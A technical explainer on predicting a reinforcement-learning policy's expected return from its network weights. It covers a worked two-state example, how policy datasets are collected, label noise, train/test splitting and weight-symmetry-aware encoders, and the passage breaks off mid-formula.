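# Predicting a reinforcement-learning policy's return from its network weights

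## What is predicted, and what counts as not running the policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. The agent observes its situation, takes an action, and receives a number that scores the result (the reward). The rule that turns its observations into actions is its policy, which nowadays is usually a neural network. Researchers normally measure how good a policy is by running it many times and averaging the rewards it collects. Since 2020, several groups have instead trained a second model, the return predictor, on many policies whose average rewards they had already measured, and used it to estimate a new policy's score from its network. Most of the evidence about return predictors comes from small networks in simulated control tasks and games.

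Predicting a policy's return without running it is attractive because running it takes time in a simulator, and on a physical system a bad trial can do irreversible damage. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Adaptation to New Environments via Policy-Dynamics Value Functions*, give the examples of a self-driving car that has to adjust to the weather and a prosthesis that has to adapt to a new wearer.

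### Policies, returns and rollouts

The standard mathematical description of an environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state and action, and a distribution over the states in which an episode can begin. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

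In Cart Pole, a common test task, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole hinged on it upright. The state is four numbers (the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole), and the agent earns a reward of one for each step the pole stays up. Faccio (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with General Evaluators and Generators of Policies*, a doctoral thesis on return predictors and their uses, mentions rewards from other tasks, such as the speed of a walking robot and the score in a game.

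A policy network for Cart Pole takes in the four numbers and outputs a probability for each of the two pushes. Two networks with the same layout differ only in their weights and biases, which are usually written together as a list, θ. *Policy Evaluation Networks* (Harb, Schaul and colleagues, 2020) used Cart Pole policies with one hidden layer of 30 units, so θ contained only about 200 numbers.

One episode of running a policy in its environment is a rollout, and the sum of the rewards in it is the return. Often the sum is discounted: a reward that arrives t steps after the start counts only γᵗ times its face value, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.8, a reward ten steps away counts for about a tenth. Two rollouts of the same policy can give different returns, because the starting state varies, the environment may be random, and the policy may itself draw its actions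 at random. The quantity of interest is the average over all this chance, the expected return:

J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t. A return predictor estimates J(θ). A single rollout gives one noisy estimate of J(θ), and averaging many rollouts gives a more accurate one.

### The function from parameters to expected return

In a given environment, a policy's weights determine its expected return. When the number of states is finite, one can write down the function from weights to return, as Harb and colleagues do.

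Fix θ. In every state the policy now gives each action a definite probability. Average the environment's transition probabilities with these action probabilities as weights, and the result is a matrix P, which holds the chance of moving from any state to any other under this policy. Average the rewards in the same way, and the result is a vector r, the mean reward the policy earns in each state. Let d₀ be the starting distribution. After t steps the distribution over states is d₀ᵀPᵗ, so the expected reward at that step is d₀ᵀPᵗr. Now add up all the steps, each with its discount:

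J(θ) = d₀ᵀ(I + γP + γ²P² + …)r = d₀ᵀ(I − γP)⁻¹r

I is the identity matrix, and the last step is the matrix version of the geometric series. The policy parameters enter only through P and r.

(The formula needs γ below 1. Each row of P sums to one, so with γ = 1 the matrix I − P has no inverse. Tasks whose episodes end after a limited number of steps avoid the problem, since the return is then a finite sum, and in Cart Pole and the other simulated control tasks Harb and colleagues predict undiscounted returns.)

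Someone who knew P and r for every policy could compute J directly. But the transition probabilities of most interesting environments are unknown, and in a task like Cart Pole the states form a continuum, so there is no finite matrix to invert. The return predictor instead learns to approximate J through ordinary supervised learning on pairs, each made of a policy and the returns that policy earned. Harb and colleagues call the approach model-free because it never estimates P or r.

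J exists, but learning it well could take any number of examples. J is also specific to one environment and one network layout. If the friction, the reward or the starting distribution changes, the same θ has a different expected return. The layout matters because 200 numbers define a policy only once we specify which connection each number belongs to.

### A worked example with two states

The appendix of *Policy Evaluation Networks* specifies an environment small enough to solve by hand, with two states, two actions and γ = 0.8.

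| State | Action | Reward | Chance of state 1 next | Chance of state 2 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | −0.45 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | second | −0.10 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 2 | first | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | second | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

State 2 is the good state. The first action is the only practical way to reach it from state 1, with a penalty of 0.45 per attempt, and the only practical way to stay there.

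Consider a policy that picks each action half the time. Its mean reward in state 1 is (−0.45 − 0.10)/2 = −0.275, and in state 2 it is 0.5. From state 1 it stays put with probability (0.60 + 0.99)/2 = 0.795 and moves to state 2 with probability 0.205. From state 2 it falls back to state 1 with probability 0.595 and stays with probability 0.405. Write v₁ and v₂ for the expected discounted return from each state. Each equals the reward now plus 0.8 times the expected value of wherever the policy lands:

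v₁ = −0.275 + 0.8(0.795v₁ + 0.205v₂)

v₂ = 0.5 + 0.8(0.595v₁ + 0.405v₂)

Collecting terms gives the system that (I − γP)⁻¹ solves:

0.364v₁ − 0.164v₂ = −0.275

−0.476v₁ + 0.676v₂ = 0.5

The determinant is 0.364 × 0.676 − 0.164 × 0.476 = 0.168, and so

v₁ = (0.676 × (−0.275) + 0.164 × 0.5)/0.168 = −0.1039/0.168 ≈ −0.618

v₂ = (0.476 × (−0.275) + 0.364 × 0.5)/0.168 = 0.0511/0.168 ≈ 0.304

Now take the policy that always chooses the first action. Its rewards and transitions come straight from the table, and the same steps lead to

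0.52v₁ − 0.32v₂ = −0.45

−0.16v₁ + 0.36v₂ = 0.5

with determinant 0.136. The solution is v₁ = −0.002/0.136 ≈ −0.015 and v₂ = 0.188/0.136 ≈ 1.382. To get J(θ), weight the two values by the starting distribution. If an episode is equally likely to begin in either state, the half-and-half policy has an expected return of about −0.157 and the always-first policy about 0.684.

A third policy, which always chooses the second action, has v₁ ≈ −0.476 and v₂ ≈ 0.124. The half-and-half policy lies exactly midway between the two pure policies, yet its return from state 1 is lower than either of theirs. In state 1 it tries to leave half the time and is penalised for each attempt, and when it does reach state 2 it soon leaves again. So J can dip between two policies even in an environment this small, and a predictor that averaged the returns of known neighbours would be badly wrong at the midpoint.

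Harb and colleagues used this environment as their first test. They drew 40 policies at random, computed their values with the exact formula, and trained a small network on 20 of them. The network's input was two numbers per policy, the probability of the first action in each state. It learned to predict the values of the other 20 policies without access to the table of rewards and transitions. The test is easy because there are only two inputs and the training values are free of noise.

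### Many policies instead of many states

Reinforcement learning already estimates returns with a value function, which ordinarily takes a state and estimates the expected return from that state onwards under one particular policy. The pair (−0.618, 0.304) is the value function of the half-and-half policy. If the agent switches to always choosing the first action, both numbers are wrong, and an ordinary value function has to be retrained on fresh experience.

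Training continually changes the policy. Tang, Meng and colleagues (2020) point out in *What About Inputing Policy in Value Function* that, during this process, an ordinary value function overwrites what it has learned about old policies. Harb and colleagues add that the value function learns from steps taken by a mixture of past policies, with no label showing which policy produced each step, so old policies still influence its estimate in ways that are hard to foresee.

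A return predictor takes a policy as input and predicts its return from one fixed starting distribution, so it has to generalise across policies rather than across states. In the example, a single model could map the half-and-half policy to −0.157 and the always-first policy to 0.684. Hybrid models take both a state and a policy, and averaging their output over the starting distribution also gives J(θ).

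### Where the idea came from

Researchers have long used simple models to approximate measurements that take a lot of time or effort. In 1951 the statisticians Box and Wilson proposed fitting simple surfaces to experimental results to find the best experimental conditions, and engineers later used such "response surfaces" or "surrogates" for designs that are slow to simulate. Harb and colleagues describe this work as related to their own, as does *Parameter-Based Value Functions* (Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2020). The older models typically treat their input as a plain list of settings and capture regularities near the points already measured. A return predictor can use the fact that its input is a network that computes actions, and Harb and colleagues regard this built-in assumption as the main difference.

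A closer precedent comes from image classification. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, trained about 120,000 small image classifiers on four datasets and predicted each one's test accuracy from its weights alone. Simple statistics of each layer's weights, such as the mean, the variance and a few percentiles, were enough for an R² above 0.98, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. They argue that the task makes sense because, for a fixed distribution of images, the weights determine the expected accuracy, even though the function relating them is unknown. The same argument applies to J(θ). Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, place this paper among the early works of a field that treats trained networks as data.

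The practical case for prediction is weaker for classifiers than for policies. Anyone with labelled images can test a classifier on them directly, and Unterthiner and colleagues, who mainly wanted to understand trained networks, concede that this would be a very strong baseline. Testing a policy directly requires rollouts, which can be slow, noisy or risky, so there is more to gain from predicting the return instead.

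Three papers applied the idea to policies in 2020. In February, Harb and colleagues introduced policy evaluation networks, which describe each policy by its outputs on a small set of probing states, artificial inputs learned together with the predictor. In June, Faccio and colleagues introduced parameter-based value functions, which take all the policy's weights as input. In October, Tang and colleagues introduced policy-extended value functions, which take a learned summary of the policy, 64 numbers long in their main experiments, and used them to make the value estimates of a standard training algorithm more accurate. Later authors have added more names, and *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites all three papers as the source of what it calls functional critics.

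### Three meanings of "without running"

Papers in this area often promise to evaluate a policy without running it, and the phrase covers three different claims.

The most important claim in practice is that a new policy's return can be estimated with *no rollouts*, meaning without running the policy in its environment. Most return predictors meet this condition, but the method of Raileanu and colleagues meets it only in part. It summarises a policy from the states and actions of a full episode, so the policy must already have run somewhere. The method then avoids a full rollout in each new environment, where the wind or the length of a limb may differ. Tang and colleagues tested two policy summaries, one computed from the weights and the other from state–action pairs, which also have to be collected by letting the policy act.

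A stricter claim is that the prediction involves *no forward pass*, meaning that nobody feeds the policy network any input. Predictors that read the weights meet this standard, including those of Faccio and colleagues and the most successful versions in Bohlinger and Peters (2025), *Massively Scaling Explicit Policy-conditioned Value Functions*. Moulin and Elbers (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, also read the weights, but they predict a slightly different target, the average reward an agent will earn in unseen versions of a game. Predictors with probing states do not qualify, since they need the policy's outputs. Avoiding probing states saves little computation. Harb and colleagues use 20, so a prediction takes 20 passes through a small network, while a single episode of a simulated walking task can take a thousand. The distinction matters more for access, because probing states also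 work on a policy that one can query but whose weights one cannot read.

The remaining claim is that the whole procedure, not just each prediction, requires *no new data* from the environment once the predictor is in use. Harb and colleagues gather their policies and returns once, train the predictor, and then use it to estimate and even improve policies. They run the improved policies only to check the result. The predictor in *Lever* (2026), a system for reusing stored policies, likewise ranks candidates entirely from information already in the library. Off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from logged experience of other policies, also needs no new data. By contrast, Faccio and colleagues mostly train their predictor alongside a learning agent. Each prediction requires no rollouts, but the agent keeps running new policies and the predictor is trained on the results.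 In a separate experiment, which meets all three claims, they freeze the predictor and train fresh policies against it with no further interaction with the environment.

| Method | Input to the predictor | Rollouts of the new policy | Forward passes of the new policy | New environment data while in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harb and colleagues | answers to probing states | no | yes | no |
| Faccio and colleagues, learning agent | all weights | no | no | yes |
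| Faccio and colleagues, frozen predictor | all weights | no | no | no |
| Tang and colleagues, summary from weights | learned summary of weights | no | no | yes |
| Raileanu and colleagues | states and actions from an episode | yes, in some environment | yes | yes, a few steps in each new environment |
| Bohlinger and Peters, raw weights | all weights | no | no | yes |
| Moulin and Elbers | weights, or statistics of them | no | no | yes, when the predictor guides training |
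| Bai and colleagues | actions and hidden activations on probing states | no | yes | yes |

All of these methods still need rollouts, because the returns in the training data come from running policies, except in toy cases like the two-state example. For Swimmer, a simulated worm that has to move forward, Harb and colleagues ran 2,000 policies for 500 episodes each, a million episodes in all, before their predictor could score an unseen policy.

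## Collecting policies and measuring their returns

Harb and colleagues build the training set for their return predictor with two nested loops. The outer loop creates policies with random weights, so it determines which policies the set contains. The inner loop runs each policy for a fixed number of episodes and stores every return, which determines how noisy the labels are.

### Where the policies come from

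Random initialisation is the way to collect policies that takes the least compute, since they need no training. Harb and colleagues use Glorot initialisation, a standard method that scales the random weights according to the sizes of the neighbouring layers. Tang and colleagues drew 20,000 networks, with 26 parameters each, for a task in which a point moves around a plane. They plotted the paths of some of them to check that the policies behaved differently.

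Random networks rarely perform well, though. Among random linear policies for Cart Pole, Harb and colleagues found a long tail of returns, with a few policies close to optimal. When they used networks with one hidden layer of 30 units, the best random policies were much worse, and they note that good ones become harder to find as networks grow. A predictor trained on such a set mostly learns how bad policies differ. For Cart Pole, Harb and colleagues deliberately restricted the set further by discarding every policy that averaged more than 30, out of a possible 100, to see whether the predictor could still lead them to much better policies.

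A second source is checkpoints, copies of a network saved at intervals during training. The checkpoints of one successful run range from useless to competent, so they cover returns that random networks miss. Peebles, Radosavovic and colleagues (2022) trained 50,000 Cart Pole policies for *Learning to Learn with Generative Models of Neural Network Checkpoints*. They trained them with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that changes the policy in small steps, and saved 200 checkpoints from each run, for a total of 10 million policies. They wanted a model that generates new weights for a requested return, but the same data would suit a return predictor.

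Return usually rises from one checkpoint to the next as training continues, and properties of the weights, such as their typical size, may change too. A predictor can then score well by detecting how long a network has trained, which may fail on a policy with a different history. *Policy Network Diffusion* (2026), which also generates weights, uses an especially narrow set of checkpoints. For each environment, it trains one converged policy further and saves checkpoints along the way. These may be enough for generating good policies, but they probably include too few failures for training a return predictor.

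Moulin and Elbers instead trained many agents separately and kept the final network of each. For CoinRun, a platform game that generates its levels from a seed number, they trained 3,000 agents on sets of 20 levels for 150,000 steps each, then scored every agent on 500 new levels. Because all the agents trained for the same number of steps, training time cannot explain the differences between them. But the training alone took 450 million steps. Final policies also tend to score alike. For Minigrid, a maze task, Moulin and Elbers therefore trained each agent on a single maze, which produced some agents that failed completely on new mazes and others that performed adequately. The researchers expected training on several mazes to bunch the scores around the average.

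Policies can be collected while an agent learns, by running noisy copies of its current policy. Before each episode, Faccio and colleagues (2020) added random noise to every weight of the current policy, then ran the noisy copy once and stored its weights and return. The copies are close to the current policy, so they show which small changes raise the return, but they reveal little about distant policies until learning has moved the agent to other parts of the parameter space. In a one-dimensional control problem with a policy simple enough to plot, the predictor was at first accurate only locally. After 1,000 episodes, it was more accurate across the whole parameter space.

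The amount of noise also matters. *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) used a standard deviation of 0.05 on most tasks but a smaller one in Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, because copies made with 0.05 very rarely earned a positive return there.

| Study and task | Source of policies | Policies | Episodes per policy | Policy network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
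| Harb and colleagues, Cart Pole | random initialisation | 1,000 | 100 | linear, or one hidden layer of 30 |
| Harb and colleagues, Swimmer | random initialisation | 2,000 | 500 | one hidden layer of 30 |
| Tang and colleagues, moving point | random initialisation | 20,000, including test policies | 50, of 10 steps each | two layers of 2 |
| Tang and colleagues, control tasks | successive policies of one PPO run | about 1,000 to 2,000 per run | those PPO runs anyway | two layers of 64 |
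| Faccio and colleagues (2020), Swimmer | noisy copies | about 100 at the first test | 1 | linear |
| Faccio and colleagues (2022), control tasks | noisy copies | latest 10,000 kept | 1 | two layers of 256 |
| Moulin and Elbers, CoinRun | final policies of separate runs | 3,000 | 500 unseen levels | small fully connected network |
| Peebles and colleagues, Cart Pole | checkpoints of 50,000 PPO runs | 10 million | return saved with each checkpoint | three layers, 32 hidden units |

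The largest policies here have two layers of 256 units and about 70,000 parameters, which is small compared with the networks of millions of parameters that *Policy Network Diffusion* works with for Atari games.

The label also depends on how reward is defined. Several simulated walkers earn a bonus of one point for each time step they stay upright. Faccio and colleagues removed this bonus in the 2022 paper because an agent searching through weights can get stuck on a policy that stands still. They also rescaled the policy's observations. If such a rescaling changes during training, the same weights can later produce different actions, so the stored return may no longer be accurate for that policy.

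### How noisy a measured return is

Suppose that the true expected returns in a population have variance Var(J), and that single episodes of one policy scatter around its J(θ) with standard deviation σ. The average of n independent episodes is then J(θ) plus an error with variance σ²/n. Across the population, measured returns have variance Var(J) + σ²/n. The share of it that reflects real differences between policies is the reliability:

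reliability = Var(J) / (Var(J) + σ²/n)

Now take a perfect predictor, one that outputs J(θ) exactly. Its covariance with the measured returns is Var(J), because the errors are unrelated to J. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

Var(J) / √(Var(J) × (Var(J) + σ²/n)) = √reliability

Even a perfect predictor cannot be expected to correlate with the measured returns more strongly than the square root of their reliability. For example, suppose the policies' true mean returns have a standard deviation of 10, and each policy's return varies across episodes with a standard deviation σ of 20. With one episode per policy, the reliability is 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2, which limits the expected correlation to √0.2, or about 0.45. Averaging over 25 episodes per policy reduces the noise variance from 400 to 16.

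| Episodes per policy | Reliability | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The cap applies to the correlation with *measured* returns. A predictor can be closer to the true J than the labels used to test it. If it correlates at 0.40 with single-episode returns in this example, its correlation with the true J is about 0.40/0.447, or 0.89. This correction requires the reliability of a single episode. Two episodes per policy are enough to estimate it, by correlating the first and second returns across many policies.

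Reliability depends on the set of policies as well as the task. If the policies' returns have a standard deviation of 5 instead of 10, then 25 episodes give a reliability of 25/(25 + 16) = 0.61, which caps the correlation at 0.78. Label noise is therefore a bigger problem for final policies, which tend to score alike, and for noisy copies of one policy. A high correlation is easier to reach on a set that mixes very poor policies with excellent ones.

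The formula assumes that σ is the same for every policy. If σ varies, the average of σ² replaces σ² in the formula, and some labels are much more accurate than others. For example, a Cart Pole policy that drops the pole immediately earns nearly the same return in every episode, while a mediocre policy may fail early in one episode and late in another.

### Many policies measured once, or a few measured well

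With a budget of 10,000 episodes, one can run 10,000 policies once each or 400 policies 25 times each. The return from a single episode is a noisy label, but its error has mean zero, so the errors average out when a predictor is fitted to many of these labels.

In a simple case, J is a linear function of 200 weights, the weights follow a normal distribution, and ordinary least squares estimates the coefficients. With p coefficients and K policies, each measured n times, the noise adds an expected squared error of about (σ²/n) × p/(K − p − 1) to predictions for new policies. With σ still at 20, the added error for 10,000 policies measured once is 400 × 200/9,799, or about 8. For 400 policies measured 25 times, it is 16 × 200/199, or about 16. The second set has much less noisy labels but about twice the added error, because 400 examples are barely enough to estimate 200 coefficients. Real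 return functions are not linear, so they need even more examples to cover the space.

For training, I expect it is better to spend episodes on measuring many policies once each than on measuring fewer policies repeatedly, provided that new policies take little compute to produce. This is true of policies made by random initialisation or by adding noise. When each policy needs its own training run, as in CoinRun, an extra episode takes little compute compared with an extra policy, so it makes sense to measure each policy over several episodes. Harb and colleagues have another reason to repeat episodes, because their predictor outputs a probability for each range of returns and they train it on a histogram of each policy's returns.

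Test policies need more accurate return measurements than training policies, because the error of a prediction for a particular policy is only clear if that policy's return is measured accurately. A sensible choice is to run one episode with each training policy and 100 with each test policy.

In the 2020 paper, Faccio and colleagues point out that about 100 single-episode evaluations in Swimmer gave them better policies than Harb and colleagues got from a million episodes. But Faccio and colleagues used linear policies, concentrated around one that was already improving, while Harb and colleagues used random networks with a hidden layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of episodes. Both groups also used deterministic policies in this task, and the simulated physics is deterministic, so only the starting state varies between episodes. This means σ is probably small,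 and 500 episodes per policy were probably far more than were needed for accurate labels.

A model can also be trained without complete episodes. In another Swimmer experiment, Faccio and colleagues recorded 100,000 steps and changed the noise on the weights every 200 steps, so each episode contained fragments of five policies. None of the 500 policies ran for a full episode, so there were no returns to use as labels. The researchers had to train a hybrid model, which takes a state as well as a policy, on the rewards of individual steps.

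### When most of the policies are bad

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot, and an episode ends when it falls. Early in training it falls almost at once. If an episode then lasts 20 steps, 20,000 steps of experience add 1,000 bad policies to the training set. Once the agent can hop for a full episode of 1,000 steps, the same amount of experience adds only 20 good ones. A predictor that samples evenly from this set trains mostly on policies that fall over and learns little about policies near the agent's current one.

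In the 2022 paper, Faccio and colleagues encountered this problem in Hopper and in Walker, a two-legged robot, and addressed it by sampling recent policies more often. A policy stored x episodes ago gets a weight of 1/x^1.1. With 10,000 stored policies, the newest 100 account for about 65% of the draws, compared with 1% under even sampling. They compared even sampling with exponents of 1.0 and 1.1, over ten training runs each, and 1.1 gave the best results on both robots. The results in other comparisons fit their explanation. In Swimmer, where episodes cannot end early, their method did better than the 2020 version even without the weighting, while in Hopper the weighting was an important part of the gain.

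The remedy relies on later policies being better. A model trained mostly on the last 100 policies will also be less accurate about older ones, which defeats part of the purpose of a return predictor. That loss is acceptable for an agent that only has to take its next step. Tang and colleagues make a similar distinction between *global* generalisation, from a set of known policies to arbitrary unknown ones, and *local* generalisation, from past policies to the next one in the same run. They suggest weighting known policies equally for global generalisation and recent policies more heavily for local generalisation.

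In a fixed collection of random policies, no policy is more recent than another. One could instead sample equally from policies with low, middle and high measured returns, but if the measurements are noisy, many policies will be in the top group by luck. At a reliability of 0.2, and assuming normal distributions, a policy measured at 30 points above the average has a true return only 6 points above it on average. Policies in the top group should be run again before anyone relies on their returns.

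### Splitting training policies from test policies

A test on unseen policies requires a rule for which policies to hold out, and the right rule depends on how the policies arose.

A random split by policy is sound for independent random networks. Tang and colleagues put 80% of their 20,000 random policies in the training set and 20% in the test set, and repeated the experiment with reshuffled sets. Such a split measures how well a predictor works on new policies drawn from the same population.

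Splitting checkpoints in the same way leaks information between the training and test sets. Peebles and colleagues saved 200 checkpoints over 500 training iterations, an average of one every 2.5 iterations, so neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights and usually similar returns. If 80% of such checkpoints are randomly assigned to training, a test checkpoint from the middle of a run has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one direct neighbour in the training set. A predictor can then do well by finding the nearest training policy and repeating its return.

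Leaving out the direct neighbours is not enough, since networks from one run share a starting point and stay recognisable. Tang and colleagues plotted learned summaries of 6,000 Ant policies from five runs, and policies from the same run formed continuous trails that differed from run to run. The safe rule is to hold out whole runs, so that all checkpoints from a run are on the same side of the split. Noisy copies of a policy also belong on the same side, as do copies with reordered hidden units, which Peebles and colleagues use to enlarge their training set. Reordered copies behave identically to the original, so the data must be split before the copies are made.

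When a predictor works alongside a learning agent, splitting the data by time gives a more realistic test than holding out whole runs, because the predictor will always have seen earlier policies from the same run. Tang and colleagues measure the error on each new policy before they train on its data. A random split would let the predictor use later policies to predict the returns of earlier ones, which it could never do while the agent is learning.

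Harder tests hold out an entire training algorithm or network layout. A predictor trained only on PPO agents may have learned patterns specific to PPO, which can be checked by testing it on policies from another method, such as an evolutionary one. Moulin and Elbers trained and tested their predictors only on PPO agents, so their accuracy figures don't show whether the predictors work for other algorithms. A split by layout is impossible for predictors that read a fixed list of weights, but it is possible for predictors with probing states, which only need the policy's outputs. In the 2022 paper, Faccio and colleagues trained a predictor on networks with two hidden layers and then used it to improve a linear policy. This tests transfer to a new layout, though it measures the results of search rather than prediction error on a held-out set.

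Moulin and Elbers hold out levels of a game, so their label measures how well an agent generalises to unseen levels. Testing whether the *predictor* generalises is a separate matter, and depends on which agents are left out of its training set.

### Public collections of trained policies

Researchers who study image classifiers can download collections of trained networks to use as training data. *Model Zoos* (2022) offers 50,360 networks trained on eight image datasets, together with sparsified versions, for a total of more than 3.8 million saved states. No such collection has become standard for policies. A March 2026 survey by Han and colleagues lists the main public collections used in research on network weights. These include image classifiers, networks that store an image or a scene in their weights, sequence models and add-ons for image generators, but no reinforcement-learning policies.

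Two public releases come close to providing suitable data for a return predictor. Peebles and colleagues have published their data, including the 10 million Cart Pole policies, but those policies all have the same layout and solve the same easy task. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) covers 55 Atari games and provides saved networks, training logs and 2,500 steps of recorded behaviour for each network. Its networks are more varied because they come from several training algorithms. But the guaranteed minimum is only three independent runs per algorithm and game, and a return predictor for one game would need hundreds or thousands of policies. Most groups therefore collect their own policies, so accuracy figures from two papers usually describe different populations, even when the task has the same name.

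## Using the weights themselves as input

Once researchers have a set of policies with measured returns, they must choose how to represent each policy as input to the return predictor. The simplest choice is θ itself, the full list of weights and biases, flattened into a vector. This loses no information, since anyone who has the vector can rebuild the policy. But the vector is long, and a great many different vectors describe the same policy.

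A policy network with 8 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and 2 outputs has 8 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 2 = 4,736 weights and 130 biases, or 4,866 parameters in all. Ordinary least squares would need more than 4,866 policies to fit even a linear function of these parameters. Doubling the width of the hidden layers raises the count to 17,922, because the matrix between the two layers grows with the square of the width. Tang and colleagues object to predictors that take raw parameters as input because there are so many parameters, and because such predictors usually learn from far fewer policies than an ordinary value function has states.

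### How many weight vectors describe one policy

Take a tiny policy with one observation x, two hidden units and one output, a force:

f(x) = v₁ tanh(w₁x + b₁) + v₂ tanh(w₂x + b₂)

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). The table shows one such network and three altered versions of it.

| Network | w₁ | b₁ | v₁ | w₂ | b₂ | v₂ | f(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
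| original | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.18 |
| hidden units swapped | −1 | 0 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.18 |
| signs of unit 1 flipped | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.18 |
| only v₁ and v₂ exchanged | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −1 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.75 |

Swapping the two units only changes the order of a sum, and flipping the signs of a unit's incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight introduces two minus signs that cancel, so both changes leave f the same for every x. Exchanging the output weights alone produces a different policy, which pushes in the opposite direction at x = 1.

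The two units can go in either order and each can have either sign, so 2 × 2² = 8 weight vectors give this same policy. Flipping the signs of both units turns the vector θ into −θ, which is 5.5 away from θ but behaves identically, while the network that pushes the other way is only 1.6 away. Distance between weight vectors is therefore a poor guide to how differently two policies behave. The midpoint between θ and −θ is a network of zeros, which never pushes.

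A hidden layer of n tanh units has n! orders and 2ⁿ combinations of signs. With two hidden layers of 64 units, the number of equivalent copies is

(64!)² × 2¹²⁸ ≈ (1.27 × 10⁸⁹)² × 3.4 × 10³⁸ ≈ 5 × 10²¹⁶

Other activation functions have different symmetries. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Flipping its signs changes the policy, but multiplying its incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number does not, so infinitely many sets of weights produce the same policy. Han and colleagues also list a symmetry of the output layer. When a softmax turns a network's outputs into probabilities, adding the same constant to every output leaves the probabilities unchanged.

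How much these copies matter depends on which policies are being compared. *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (Faccio, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) notes that the problem starts as soon as a policy has a hidden layer, so it doesn't affect the linear policies in some of the 2020 experiments, which have no hidden units to reorder. It also largely spares policies made by adding noise to a single policy, since they all stay close to the same arrangement of units. Separate training runs settle on different arrangements, and random initialisation makes every arrangement equally likely.

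In randomly initialised tanh networks, a hidden unit's weights are equally likely to have either sign at any given return, so no single weight entering or leaving a hidden unit correlates with the return. A linear predictor on the flattened weight vector can therefore learn only from the output biases. With ReLU units, the signs are informative, but corresponding weights of all units in a layer have the same correlation with the return, so a linear predictor can use only sums over units. A predictor with hidden layers can do better, but it has to learn from examples that reordering hidden units, or flipping the signs of all of a tanh unit's weights, leaves the policy unchanged.

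One remedy is to change the data rather than the predictor. Researchers can add reordered copies to the training set, as Peebles and colleagues do, or reorder each policy's units to match a reference network as closely as possible. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces*, compared both approaches with a network that has the reordering symmetry built in. That network did significantly better on their tasks, none of which involved predicting returns.

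### Summary statistics and set encoders

A drastic way to shorten the input is to replace each layer by a few statistics. For a matrix with N weights w₁, …, w_N, these are the mean m, the variance s² and some percentiles:

m = (1/N) Σ wᵢ

s² = (1/N) Σ (wᵢ − m)²

The p-th percentile is the value below which p per cent of the weights lie. The minimum, the maximum and the three quartiles bring the total to seven numbers for each matrix or bias vector. The example policy has three matrices and three bias vectors, so it yields 42 numbers, however wide its hidden layers are. Computing them takes little more than one pass through the weights.

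Statistics describe the typical size and spread of the weights in each layer. Reordering hidden units does not change them, but flipping signs or rescaling does. More seriously, statistics discard which connection each weight belongs to. For example, swapping a good Cart Pole policy's first-layer weights for the cart's position with those for the pole's angle leaves every statistic the same. But the policy now reacts to the position as if it were the angle, and will almost certainly drop the pole. Statistics can still predict return well where it correlates with weight size, as it may among checkpoints.

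Tang and colleagues keep more of the structure. Their encoder takes one hidden or output unit at a time, joins its incoming weights and bias into a vector, and passes this through a small network φ. It then averages the results over the layer:

eₗ = (1/nₗ) Σⱼ φₗ(wₗⱼ, bₗⱼ)

Here nₗ is the number of units in layer l, and wₗⱼ contains the weights entering unit j. The averages for all layers together form the policy representation. Because φ processes one unit at a time, its input size grows with the width of the previous layer rather than the size of the whole weight matrix.

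Averaging makes the order of units within a layer irrelevant, but this accounts for only half of the symmetry. Swapping two hidden units also reorders the weights entering each unit of the next layer, and φ is sensitive to that order. In the two-unit example, the swap leaves the first average unchanged but changes the input to the second from (1.5, 0.4) to (0.4, 1.5). Exchanging only v₁ and v₂ has the same effect on both averages. The encoder therefore gives the same representation to the two resulting policies, which push in opposite directions at x = 1, because averaging discards which incoming and outgoing weights belong to the same unit.

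The flaw probably did little harm in the experiments of Tang and colleagues, because they mostly compare successive policies from one training run, where the hidden units stay in the same order. They also train the encoder with extra objectives. One of these is to recover the policy's actions from its representation, which makes the representation more likely to reflect differences in behaviour.

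### Networks that respect the order symmetry

A reordering σ of the hidden units leaves the expected return unchanged, so J(σθ) = J(θ). This property is called invariance. Averaging each layer's weights at the outset makes a predictor invariant, but it discards nearly all the information in them. It is better to first compute new features for every weight using *equivariant* layers, and to average only at the end. With equivariant layers, reordering the policy's units reorders the features in the same way and changes nothing else.

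Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals*, derived the most general linear layer of this kind for the case where the units of every layer may change places. Let Wⱼₖ be the weight from unit k to unit j in the next layer. Leaving out biases, its new value is

H(W)ⱼₖ = Σₛ aₛ × (mean of all weights in matrix s)
 + b × (mean of weights leaving k) + b′ × (mean of weights entering k)
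 + c × (mean of weights entering j) + c′ × (mean of weights leaving j)
 + d × Wⱼₖ

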